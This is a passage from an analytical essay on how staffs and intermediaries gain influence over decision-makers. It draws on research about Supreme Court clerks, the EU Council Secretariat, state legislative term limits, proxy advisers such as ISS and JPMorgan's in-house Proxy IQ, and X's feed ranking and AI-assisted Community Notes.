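The average effect was small. If a justice went from her most liberal group of clerks to her most conservative, she would cast about 4 per cent more conservative votes. The Court decided an average of 92 cases a term in the 2000s, so this is roughly two votes a year. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could plausibly be between about 1 and 7 per cent.

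The effect was much larger in important cases. The same change of clerks was associated with 17 per cent more conservative votes in cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times*, 22 per cent more in cases that experts classed as legally major, and 12 per cent more where the justices were fairly evenly divided. The researchers found practically no effect in low-profile and legally minor cases.

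Clerks' greater influence in major cases is the reverse of what one would expect if they gained power because justices weren't paying attention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has the most real authority over matters the superior has not looked into, and a justice is most likely to leave a dull tax case to her clerks. Bonica and colleagues conclude that clerks influence justices mostly by persuading them. A justice torn over a major case may listen to a clerk who cares about it, while a one-sided case leaves little to argue about. The gap between major and minor cases was similar when the researchers left out unanimous decisions, so those decisions do not explain the whole pattern.

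Several checks support the result. A justice's votes moved with the politics of her current clerks, but not with those of the clerks she employed one or two years before or after. The hiring dates fit the method's assumptions less well. In the researchers' survey of former clerks, the average clerk had been hired ten months before starting, and justices appeared to have hired many clerks after the preceding term had begun. An analysis limited to cases argued from January to June gave an estimate of the same size but with less certainty. The missing donors probably make the estimate too low. In one simulation, the true effect was about double the measured one.

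Bonica and colleagues consider persuasion less worrying than delegation, since the justice still makes the decision. That is reasonable if the clerk argues openly, but it is hard to tell an honest memo from one that leaves out the best case for the other side. They also measured only how justices voted on cases the Court had agreed to hear. The 4 per cent therefore excludes any influence clerks had over which cases the Court heard, which is agenda power in the strict sense.

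The article includes an anecdote about a clerk whose draft accidentally changed a Supreme Court decision. In 1963 Richard Posner, later a famous judge, was clerking for Justice Brennan. He apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the opposite outcome from the one the justices had agreed on. Brennan and his colleagues found it convincing and changed their votes.

### The EU's Council Secretariat

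The secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, is a closer parallel to a mediator that summarises and drafts. Its officials also serve the conferences at which governments rewrite the EU's treaties. They prepare papers on each issue, record where governments stand and write possible treaty articles. The officials have no vote, and every government has a veto.

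The political scientist Derek Beach studied EU treaty negotiations because they seemed an unlikely place for staff to gain power. Andrew Moravcsik, a leading scholar of European integration, had argued that governments have the information and skill to strike these bargains themselves. Beach reasoned that if a secretariat mattered there, it could matter almost anywhere. He traced proposals from early papers to the final treaties and interviewed officials from the Secretariat, national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

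Beach judged the Secretariat very influential in the 1996–97 conference that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam. The agenda was long and technical, and national delegations had more documents than they could master. The Secretariat had legal experts who knew the treaties well. Governments also trusted it enough to tell it privately what they could accept, which they would not tell each other. It wrote the protocol on subsidiarity (the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't do the job well enough) with little input from national delegates.

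Another of its papers shaped the rules on "flexibility", which let some countries integrate further without the rest. In November 1996, eight of the fifteen governments favoured allowing this in foreign policy. The treaty did not allow it, which matched the Secretariat's position. This suggests that the Secretariat had influence, but any government that disliked the idea could have vetoed it, so the Secretariat may only have written down a result that was already likely.

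The Secretariat's own clearest gain came when France and Britain disagreed about who should represent EU foreign policy. It brokered a compromise under which its secretary-general would take on the new post of High Representative. On other points it got much less than it wanted. It pressed for the EU to have full legal personality, meaning the capacity to sign agreements in its own name, calling this the "most straightforward option" in its paper. France and Britain opposed this, and the EU did not formally acquire that status until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

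Beach judges that the Secretariat's influence had fallen to a moderate level by the 2000 conference, which led to the Treaty of Nice. Its officials were no less expert than before, but the main questions were now how many votes each country should have and how many commissioners there should be. National leaders didn't need legal advice to see when their country would lose votes to a neighbour. One of the Secretariat's suggestively worded papers had no effect on the outcome. The Secretariat kept its influence over details. It wrote the draft articles on closer cooperation between groups of countries, often with little input from the French presidency that chaired the talks. At the final summit, it found a legal formula on trade that let France, Denmark and Greece accept a deal.

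In the Lisbon Treaty, governments later moved the High Representative's job from the Secretariat to a separate office-holder with a diplomatic service. They had given the Secretariat that role themselves, and it had been in effect for some ten years.

Beach's method can trace a sentence from a draft into a treaty, but it can't show what governments would have agreed to without that draft. Some of his interviewees also had an interest in making the Secretariat sound important. The contrast between the two conferences is more persuasive than any single example, because much the same organisation, doing much the same job, had more influence when its members knew less about what they wanted.

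### When the members leave

Between 1990 and 1994, 21 US states limited how long their legislators could serve. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, a review of the research, count 15 states that still had limits. The limits, of six to twelve years, forced out experienced members. At one point, 84 per cent of Michigan's upper house was new. Civil servants, lobbyists and the legislature's own staff faced no such limit. If long service brings power, these groups should have gained power as experienced legislators left.

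The executive branch did gain power under term limits. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) surveyed all fifty states and found that limits increased the power of governors and the bureaucracy over what legislatures produced. The survey measured perceptions, but budget data support the same conclusion. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) compared the budgets that California's governors proposed with the ones the legislature passed, line by line in three areas of spending, and matched years with similar politics. The figures below show the legislature's changes as a percentage of final spending.

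| Area | 1980–81 (before limits) | 2000–01 (after) | 1987–88 (before limits) | 1997–98 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8 | 8.7 | 21.2 | 3.7 |
| Higher education | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Business services | 7.4 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| All three | 19.5 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 6.8 |

The totals fell by more than half under both Democratic governors (1980–81 and 2000–01) and Republican ones. But health care accounts for the entire fall. In higher education the legislature changed about as much as before, and in business services, a tiny part of the total, it changed more. On these figures alone, something peculiar to health budgets could be responsible. Evidence from other states strengthens the case that term limits were the cause. Cain and Kousser report that Kousser found the same decline in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, while legislatures gained budget power in Illinois and New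 Mexico, which had no term limits.

California's legislators also asked agencies fewer questions. Their formal budget requests for information averaged 199 a year in the late 1980s and about 119 in the six years after voters approved term limits. Most veterans were still in office for much of the second period, so a loss of experience can't explain the initial drop. Legislators may have lost interest in supervising agencies that would outlast them. A committee chair in the state senate told the researchers that the bureaucracies "know that they can wait us out".

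It is much less clear that legislative staff gained power. A survey-based book by Carey, Niemi and Powell had earlier suggested that power was moving to governors and "possibly legislative staffers". Pew Charitable Trusts' *report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes a study in which new members, and especially committee chairs, had to rely on the institutional knowledge of staff. But members can rely on staff for knowledge without doing what staff want. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* reports that the journalist Alan Greenblatt saw little evidence that staff had used the turnover to impose their own views on newcomers, and staff often left as fast as the members did.

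California is a poor test of staff power because the measure that limited terms also cut the legislature's budget by 22 per cent. One of the expert, nonpartisan offices closed and the others lost at least a third of their posts, while members' political aides fared better. The state lost experienced legislators and advisers at the same time, and the governor gained from both losses. A legislature's own staff can be its main defence against better-informed outsiders, so cutting them doesn't necessarily return power to the members.

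One investigation shows how that defence can work. In 1999 a resident asked the staff of California's Senate Insurance Committee how the state's insurance commissioner was paying for advertisements in which he appeared. The staff investigated, newspapers and both chambers followed, and the commissioner resigned within nine months. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had described this kind of control through complaints. It worked under term limits, but it depended heavily on a few veterans and on a Speaker who paid for outside investigators.

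The findings on lobbyists conflict. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing*, 74 per cent of lobbyists in a 2001 study said legislators knew less about the issues than before, and more than 60 per cent said interest groups had gained clout. Niemi and Rulison write that new members need lobbyists' information more but trust lobbyists less, and that lobbyists lose old friendships when veteran members leave.

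Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, used 28 years of lobbying records from all the states to test the part about friendships. They measured the fraction of all possible pairs of clients that shared a lobbyist. A high figure means that a few well-connected lobbyists represent many interests. Term limits were associated with less of this concentration. The result suggests that lobbyists who relied on long-standing relationships lost influence, though it does not show that lobbyists as a group did.

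Even within legislatures, the evidence is mixed. Carey and his co-authors found that party leaders and committee chairs lost influence under term limits, but an analysis published by LSE (2020) links term limits to more powerful Speakers. The two may be measuring different things, since the LSE analysis counts a Speaker's formal powers, such as control over committee seats, while Carey and his co-authors surveyed people about influence. A Speaker may have more formal powers than her predecessors but less influence if she has to leave just as she learns to use them.

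Term limits also have no clear effect on the policies that legislatures pass. Niemi and Rulison found that the process was more chaotic under term limits, but the results were much the same in nature and quality. Any shift of power to the executive had little measurable effect on the average law.

### The conditions under which staffs gained power

Staffs gained most where members could not easily check their work. A justice can read the briefs herself and knows more law than her clerks, and clerks had a small effect on average. Delegates at Amsterdam could not master every protocol. Niskanen's sponsor is the extreme case, because its only source of information on costs is the bureau requesting the money.

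For staffs to gain influence, members also had to be undecided. Members may be undecided because they are overloaded, which fits the technical parts of the Amsterdam treaty. They may also be undecided because a question is hard, since clerks mattered most in cases that justices took very seriously but found difficult. At Nice, governments were busy and the stakes were high, but they knew what they wanted on votes and seats, so the Secretariat had little influence over either.

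Staffs in both settings gained influence by controlling the draft, and software that drafts might too, but there is little evidence of how much. The Secretariat's papers and Posner's mistaken opinion show that drafts changed or shaped results. Bonica and colleagues tested whether clerks had more effect on justices who let them write first drafts, but their estimate, though positive, was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

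Weak rivals also helped staffs and governors gain power. The Secretariat shared its role with the Commission in the treaty talks of the 1980s but held it alone in the 1990s. Governors in term-limited states faced legislatures that had lost experienced members and, in California, analysts as well. In the printers' union, by contrast, a second party was ready to take over.

Long tenure, the condition that Michels stressed, has limited support. Clerks influence justices within a single year, and Bonica and colleagues found no sign that this influence varied over a justice's career. Personal tenure can't explain why governors gained power either, because nearly three-quarters of states limit governors' terms too. The administration behind them lasted, as did the governor's right to write the first version of the budget. Staying longer than the members probably matters most for resisting supervision,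 as when agencies in California waited out the legislators.

The Secretariat also benefited from a reputation for impartiality. Governments confided in it because they thought it cared more about reaching an agreement than about what the agreement said. This trust let it push its own preferences, but only discreetly. Beach describes an invisible line between acceptable and excessive partiality, and governments are likely to stop confiding in a secretariat they catch crossing it.

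## Do shareholders follow the advisers who brief them on votes?

Proxy advisers, who brief investors on company votes, serve thousands of clients at once, whereas clerks and secretariats usually work for a single body. Enough of these votes have published results for economists to estimate how much the advice affects them.

Shareholders vote on directors, mergers, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. A fund that owns shares in 3,000 companies might face 25,000 such decisions a year, many in the same few weeks of spring. Studying them all would be expensive, and a single vote hardly affects the fund's returns. Under US law, funds are still expected to vote with care. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) traces this expectation to a 1974 pensions law and a 2003 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

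Many funds therefore pay an adviser to collect the facts about each vote, write a report and recommend how to vote. The adviser can also handle the mechanics of voting. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, has more than 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis, which entered the market in 2003, has about 1,300. According to Banking Dive, the two had around 97 per cent of the market in 2024.

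Company boards and shareholders who submit proposals decide what goes on the ballot, so the advisers are not agenda setters in the strict sense. Any agenda power they have must come from the information they supply and from what companies do to win their approval.

### Why agreement proves little

Investors' votes track ISS's advice. Lux and colleagues cite figures on how 713 institutional investors voted on "say on pay", a non-binding shareholder vote on executives' pay. The institutions voted 95.3 per cent of their shares for pay plans that ISS supported and 67.6 per cent for plans that it opposed.

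Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, warned against treating such gaps as a measure of the advisers' power. They gave four reasons why advice and votes might match. The adviser and the investors may react to the same facts, such as a director's poor attendance. Investors may make up their own minds using facts from the adviser's report. They may have hired an adviser whose principles they already shared. Or they may simply follow the recommendation, the only one of the four reasons that Choi and colleagues consider truly causal.

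Shared facts and shared principles are good reasons to discount the raw gap, but the adviser's role as a source of facts is harder to dismiss. If a report omits that a board ignored an earlier shareholder vote, and a fund backs the directors as a result, the adviser has steered the fund's vote even though the fund reached its own conclusion. Choi and colleagues accept that selecting which facts to report gives an adviser some power, but they think it is an overstatement to say that the adviser has power over the vote.

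One study estimated that a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS shifts 6 to 10 per cent of votes in uncontested director elections, compared with 19 per cent in an earlier study. It used individual investors' votes as a stand-in for how institutions would vote if ISS did not exist.

Later research using a similar comparison suggests the opposite. Lux and colleagues report a study in which, when ISS opposed management, support was 50.7 percentage points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. They treat the individuals as a natural control group. But people who never read the pay report would hardly react to a bad pay plan, whatever ISS said, so we can't infer from their steady support how a fund would have voted without ISS.

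### A cutoff that works like an experiment

Malenko and Shen (2018, first published in 2016) found a better comparison in a rule that ISS used in 2010 and 2011 to decide which companies' pay to examine closely. ISS compared each company's shareholder returns over one year and over three years with the median for its industry. A company below the median on both measures got an in-depth review. Others were likely to get a favourable recommendation without one.

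Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, since small movements in share prices can put a company on either side. But the companies just below are much more likely to get negative advice. If support for executive pay also drops suddenly at the median, the advice is the most plausible cause.

Among companies within ten points of the line, those just below it were about 20 percentage points more likely to receive negative advice, and their average shareholder support was about 5 points lower. The 20 companies in every 100 whose advice changed must account for the whole fall, so each lost about 25 points. Malenko and Shen's main estimate, from 403 companies within five points of the line, was also about 25 points. In that group, the chance of negative advice rose from 10 per cent just above the line to 25 per cent just below it.

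In 2012, after ISS stopped using the rule, the sudden drop in support disappeared. The rule did not apply to votes on directors, and support in those votes showed no such drop. These checks make it unlikely that shareholders were using the same cutoff themselves.

Malenko (2016) cautions in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* that the design gives no causal estimate for other kinds of vote, for companies far from the line or for later years. The 25 points also include the effect of the report behind the recommendation, since a closer review can bring unflattering facts to investors' attention. The study is therefore good evidence that advisers steer votes, but it can't show how many investors followed the advice without reading the reasons.

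Malenko and Shen's estimate may not conflict with the much lower one from Choi and colleagues, who studied director elections, where investors may need less help. It is also fairly imprecise. It is significant at the 5 per cent level, which makes zero unlikely but may not rule out a figure near 10.

ISS had more influence at companies with many institutional owners and no dominant one, and at companies where more of those owners had small stakes or traded often. Such investors gain least from doing their own research. This pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority.

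The largest investors are more independent. Research cited by Lux and colleagues found that index funds sided with management in 55.5 per cent of its disputes with ISS. At the other extreme, 114 institutions with $5 trillion in assets matched one of the two advisers on at least 99.5 per cent of votes in 2020, a practice critics call "robovoting". That figure is a little less striking given that about 95 per cent of ballot items are routine. An investor who agreed on all of those and rejected the advice on one contested item in ten would still reach 99.5 per cent.

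### Influence before the vote

Negative advice rarely defeats a pay plan. In Malenko and Shen's full sample, 29 of the 256 plans that ISS opposed failed, and none of the 1,764 it supported did. But companies respond to dissent well below the level that would defeat a plan. Malenko and Shen cite a British study in which about 80 per cent of companies with more than 20 per cent dissent removed controversial pay practices.

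Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that before the first compulsory say-on-pay votes in the United States, in 2011, a significant number of companies changed executive pay to fit the advisers' known preferences. This is agenda power, because it changes what shareholders vote on. Comparing advice with votes doesn't reveal this influence, since a company that adapts in time wins both ISS's approval and the shareholders'.

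Share prices reacted negatively to these changes, which suggests investors thought the new pay plans were worse. But the same kind of pressure can help shareholders. ISS reviews how companies engage with their shareholders after a poor say-on-pay result, and *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies on either side of the threshold for that review. Those under review engaged much more, and shareholders appeared to value it.

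A rival can limit an adviser's freedom to favour some companies. ISS sells consulting to companies as well as advice to the investors who vote at their shareholder meetings. Lux and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Tao Li, which found that ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients, relative to other companies, once Glass Lewis began covering them. This is probably because investors could then compare two reports on the same company. Li had to infer who the clients were from company size, so the evidence is indirect.

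### JPMorgan replaces its advisers

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm announced that it would stop using outside advisers for votes at US companies and rely instead on Proxy IQ, its own AI platform, which gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell) reports that Proxy IQ also gives recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. *Letter to Shareholders* (Erdoes, 2026) dates full use from 1 April and puts the client assets involved at more than $7 trillion. Wells Fargo announced a similar change the same month as JPMorgan.

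Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan had planned to remove outside recommendations from its internal voting systems by the end of 2024. JPMorgan also had a grievance against ISS and Glass Lewis, which had advised its own shareholders to vote against the pay of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and against his also chairing the board. Dimon had accused them of "undue influence".

The advisers were under political pressure too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that accused them of promoting political agendas, particularly on diversity and the environment, and told three federal agencies to review how the government regulates them. Ahmadi's *2026 Proxy Season* reports that no sweeping federal rules had followed by mid-2026. The Justice Department has since withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take enforcement action against ISS, according to Law360's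 *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

Both firms were already moving away from giving every client the same advice. ISS applied about 480 customised voting policies in 2025. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025, before the order, that it would stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027.

In 2024 the two firms disagreed about a plan by AtriCure, a medical-device company, to shield its officers from some lawsuits. Reasonable investors could have taken either side, but Glass Lewis gave all its clients the same recommendation. The complaint about such uniform advice is fair, and customised policies would address it, at least for clients that write their own. Lux and colleagues note that clients without the resources to write one may stay with a default, and even a client with its own policy relies on the adviser for facts.

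### The 2026 voting season

The advisers' influence appears to have shrunk, but the decline began well before JPMorgan left. Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, compared average support for pay plans that ISS favoured with support for those it opposed:

| Companies | Gap in 2021 | Gap by mid-season 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell 3000 (most listed US companies) | 27.7 points | 19.8 points |
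| S&P 500 (large companies) | 29.9 points | 22.6 points |

This is the raw gap that Choi and colleagues warned about. It could shrink because investors listen to ISS less, or because ISS has begun to oppose milder cases. Votes on plans to pay staff in shares give clearer evidence that investors listen less. ISS opposed many more of these plans than a few years earlier, but the voting results barely changed.

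Jones and colleagues call the season one of "continuity, not disruption". *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) likewise finds that the advisers are still influential but "less determinative" as investors give more weight to their own analysis. In the first half of 2026, 19 of 2,179 say-on-pay votes failed, down from 25 in 2025.

These totals can't show how Proxy IQ affected JPMorgan's own votes. Erdoes describes the system's scale but gives no voting results. But US mutual funds must publish their votes, so researchers could check how often JPMorgan's funds agreed with ISS on contested items before and after the change. If the rate hardly moved, switching to Proxy IQ would have had little effect on how the bank votes.

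### Decades of dependence, and a way out

An intermediary does not always gain more power over each decision as people keep using it. Two firms have dominated the market for decades, and regulation encouraged funds to rely on them, yet ISS's influence on each vote shows no sign of steady growth. The raw say-on-pay gap was about 24 points in Malenko and Shen's sample from 2010 and 2011, about 28 in 2021 and about 20 in 2026. The samples differ, so small changes mean little.

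JPMorgan's exit shows that long dependence can end, but the bank was unusually well placed to leave because its analysts cover more than 5,000 companies and it could afford to build its own system. Smaller funds, which seem to rely on the advice most, have neither advantage. If mainly large investors leave, ISS will lose influence over the total vote, but its remaining clients will depend on it as much as before.

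AI may also make it cheaper for investors who can't build their own tools to stop using proxy advisers, because reading thousands of company filings was the expensive part. Lux and colleagues describe a platform that extracts the relevant data for these investors. It comes from Broadridge, a company that distributes and processes proxy votes.

### Where the power went

Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, argues that JPMorgan may be "quietly installing itself" as a new gatekeeper. This is largely right about the bank's own votes. ISS and Glass Lewis no longer influence those votes, but someone still has to turn the papers from 3,000 meetings into recommendations, and the bank now does this in-house. A portfolio manager who had no time to check ISS's report on a company still has no time to check the one from Proxy IQ, the bank's own system.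 In both cases she keeps the formal authority, unlike someone whose AI delegate speaks for them, but whoever sets the criteria may still hold the real authority.

The move did improve some things. JPMorgan can change its criteria without persuading a vendor, and a mistake in Proxy IQ affects one investor's votes rather than those of thousands of clients. Power is therefore less concentrated across the market, even if it is no weaker inside the bank.

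Outsiders may find voting assessments harder to challenge when an investor's internal software replaces a proxy adviser such as ISS. ISS publishes its guidelines, and companies can answer its reports in public. JPMorgan itself did so in May 2026, when it disputed ISS's analysis of its board in a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. A company has less to answer if nobody outside the investor sees the assessment. Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* describes voting in 2026 as both less transparent and less predictable.

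Concentration could also return earlier, in the supply of data. Lux and colleagues see little risk of a conflict of interest in a platform like Broadridge's, because it supplies data and leaves the recommendation to the investor. But Choi and colleagues pointed out that an information supplier has power through its choice of facts. Broadridge reports that its extraction is 95 per cent accurate before human review, which would leave 50 errors in every 1,000 items for reviewers to catch. If many investors bought the same data, they could apply different voting policies and still share any errors and omissions that the reviewers missed.

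## Have platforms' ranking and moderation systems taken decisions from users?

For years, social media platforms have used software to direct the attention of large numbers of people. They choose which posts people see, decide what may be published and with what warning, and set the rules for both. A platform can share one of these powers and keep the others. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers decide which corrections appear beneath posts, but X's software determines who sees the posts.

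### How a feed sets an agenda

Before Twitter introduced a feed algorithm in 2016, users saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For You" feed now adds posts from strangers and puts everything in an order of its own. X (2026) describes the process in the notes to its published code. The software collects candidate posts and drops some, such as those the user has already seen. A model then predicts how likely she is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

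score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The software makes some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top few.

Suppose a user has a 4 per cent chance of replying to post A and a 10 per cent chance of liking it, and a 1 per cent chance of replying to post B and a 40 per cent chance of liking it. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 13.5, A scores 0.64 and B about 0.54, so A ranks first. If a reply counts for only 5, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.45, so B ranks first, although neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed.

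The weight for likes is invented, but the two for replies are real. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. It describes predicting reactions as a forecasting task and choosing the weights as a judgment by the platform. The forecast is based on users' behaviour, but users have no say in the weights.

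The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so it always produces a full ranking and voting cycles don't arise. The platform's agenda power comes from the scoring weights and from the small number of places at the top. Hardly anybody sees a post that ranks 400th, even though nobody has rejected it.

Outsiders have had trouble checking how X uses this power. In a 2023 post quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), X's owner, Elon Musk, promised that open code would let anyone determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that the code released in January 2026 appeared to omit the weights and came without information on the training data. The institute's Gregor Wiedemann argued that a political slant no longer has to be written into the code, since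 a model trained on likes and replies can learn that anger holds attention. X's August release included the weights, but someone who knows that a reply has a weight of 5 still can't tell which posts the model predicts will draw replies.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The best evidence on X's own algorithm comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, so some had to switch from the feed they normally used.

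Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on current issues to the right. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those switched to the algorithm said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who were switched also held more negative views of Ukraine's president and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. The shift across all the policy questions was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

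Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though three times as many people were in that comparison. Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so the chronological feed still contained those activists' posts. However, the people who started on the chronological feed were the quarter of users who had left X's default. They may react differently from everyone else, and the experiment can't show how much the algorithm had already influenced the other three-quarters.

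This result affects how to interpret some earlier studies. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources also found no effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may already have shaped whom a user follows, which a temporary change to her feed does not undo. The Meta studies are therefore good evidence that changing the feed for a few months has little effect, but much weaker evidence that the original ranking had little effect.

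Other researchers have kept X's algorithm and re-ranked what it produced. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to do this for 1,256 people over ten days, the first three of which served as a baseline. A language model picked out posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The true size of either effect could be close to zero or above 4 degrees.

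On average, participants viewed 158 posts a day, and the second group saw only about 11 extra hostile posts a day. About 74 per cent of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. A platform could presumably make a change of this size without its users noticing.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 US election, five alternative algorithms promoted material such as posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible outlets. Taken together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, when that gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for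 the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, all specified in advance, so one could have shown an effect by chance. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, though, which makes the fall in polarization more credible. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its ranking on phones as well might have a larger effect.

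Ranking therefore steers opinion, though only slightly over the periods tested. It is harder to argue that ranking controls users. Anyone on X can switch to the chronological feed, and in 2023 a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's study had done so. But users can't easily recover the list of accounts they would have followed without the algorithm. None of these experiments measured a collective decision, and a shift of two degrees in how people feel about a party may not change any votes.

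### How Community Notes decides what to publish

Through Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021, X has given users real power over the short corrections added to misleading posts. A volunteer writes a note, normally with a source, and other volunteers rate how helpful it is. An algorithm then uses the ratings to determine whether everyone on X will see the note.

The algorithm does not simply count approvals. As Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, explains, it infers each rater's viewpoint from patterns in past ratings and looks for notes that people on both sides find helpful. In outline, it models each rating as follows:

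rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The slant term absorbs support that comes from one side only, and publication depends on the helpfulness that remains.

In a simplified example, 90 raters belong to one camp (viewpoint +1) and 10 to the other (−1), and all are equally lenient. Everyone in the first camp likes note A and everyone in the second dislikes it, so A has 90 per cent approval. The formula fits these ratings with a general level of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. Note B has 80 per cent approval in each camp, which gives it a level of 0.8 and no slant. B therefore ranks above A, even though fewer people like it. Under this rule, a simple majority no longer decides the outcome, and each camp has something close to a veto.

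This makes publication slow and rare. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings, and roughly 90 per cent of notes never appear. Some don't win support from both sides, but many don't attract enough raters.

### AI writers and human raters

Since September 2025, approved AI systems have been able to propose notes but not rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, which X built and runs. The table combines the paper's figures for June 2026 with Purnell's monthly counts of proposed notes and the shares of published notes in *Grok, is this true?* from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

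| Period | AI share of proposed notes | AI share of published notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5.6% | about 11% |
| January 2026 | 9.9% | about 18% (first few weeks) |
| June 2026 (X's writer alone) | 41% | 52% |

In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described power over the notes as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The figures from Miller and colleagues suggest that power was passing mainly to X. The Community Writer uses several accounts, so the eight accounts are not necessarily eight independent writers.

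It is harder to establish whether the AI systems have driven people out, because human participation was already falling. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* (2025) reports 26 per cent fewer notes and 8.4 per cent fewer active authors in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. AI writers had produced fewer than 2,000 notes by then, so they can't have caused much of the decline. Grok, the chatbot that X users can ask to check a post, is a likelier cause. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all dropped below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok arrived on the platform. But a comparison with a projected trend can't exclude other causes.

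People then kept writing notes at a similar or higher rate during the AI writers' first months. Purnell counts about 60,000 human notes in September 2025 and about 69,000 in February 2026. The March count of 54,000 covers only the days up to 23 March, when Purnell downloaded the data. At that rate, the full month would have exceeded 70,000. These counts end before the AI share of notes rose fastest.

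A rough calculation suggests that fewer human-written notes are now published. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's AI writer still produced 52 per cent of them, as it had in June, everyone else, including other AI systems, produced about a tenth fewer than the total in September 2025 (1.86 × 0.48 ≈ 0.89). People may be writing less, or raters may be spending their time on AI notes instead. Either way, AI writers have added far more published notes than they have displaced.

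Miller and colleagues see AI and human writers as complementary. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a published note had only AI notes, and the team infers that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be right, but when X's AI writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, X's was first 60 per cent of the time. A volunteer who finds a decent note already there has little reason to write one. Nobody knows how many of the posts with only AI notes would eventually have received a human one.

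The raters still decide which notes appear, which matters because proposed notes can be wrong. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a television clip of a protest in Boston to 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post that he later deleted.

X's software has gained more influence over what the raters judge. In June the largest stream of candidate posts contained about 683,000 posts on which users had requested a note or otherwise signalled doubt. A model discarded 83 per cent of them as unlikely to end in a published note. After further filters, X's writer proposed notes on about 9,000 of the posts, of which 946 ended up with a published note. The stream had included 73 per cent of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, but the model's selection reduced that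 share to 56 per cent. The model therefore discarded nearly a quarter of the posts in the stream on which people went on to write successful notes.

X's AI writer also learns from past ratings which drafts people are likely to approve, and it submits the most promising ones. This resembles the "greedy" agenda setter in the work of Ali and colleagues, who proposes the option she likes best among those that will pass. But X's writer aims for the raters' approval itself, and it has no monopoly on proposals, since anyone enrolled can write a rival note, even on a post that the model discarded. The mixed system proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) relies on people to find topics that the AI writers overlook, a safeguard that works only if enough people keep writing.

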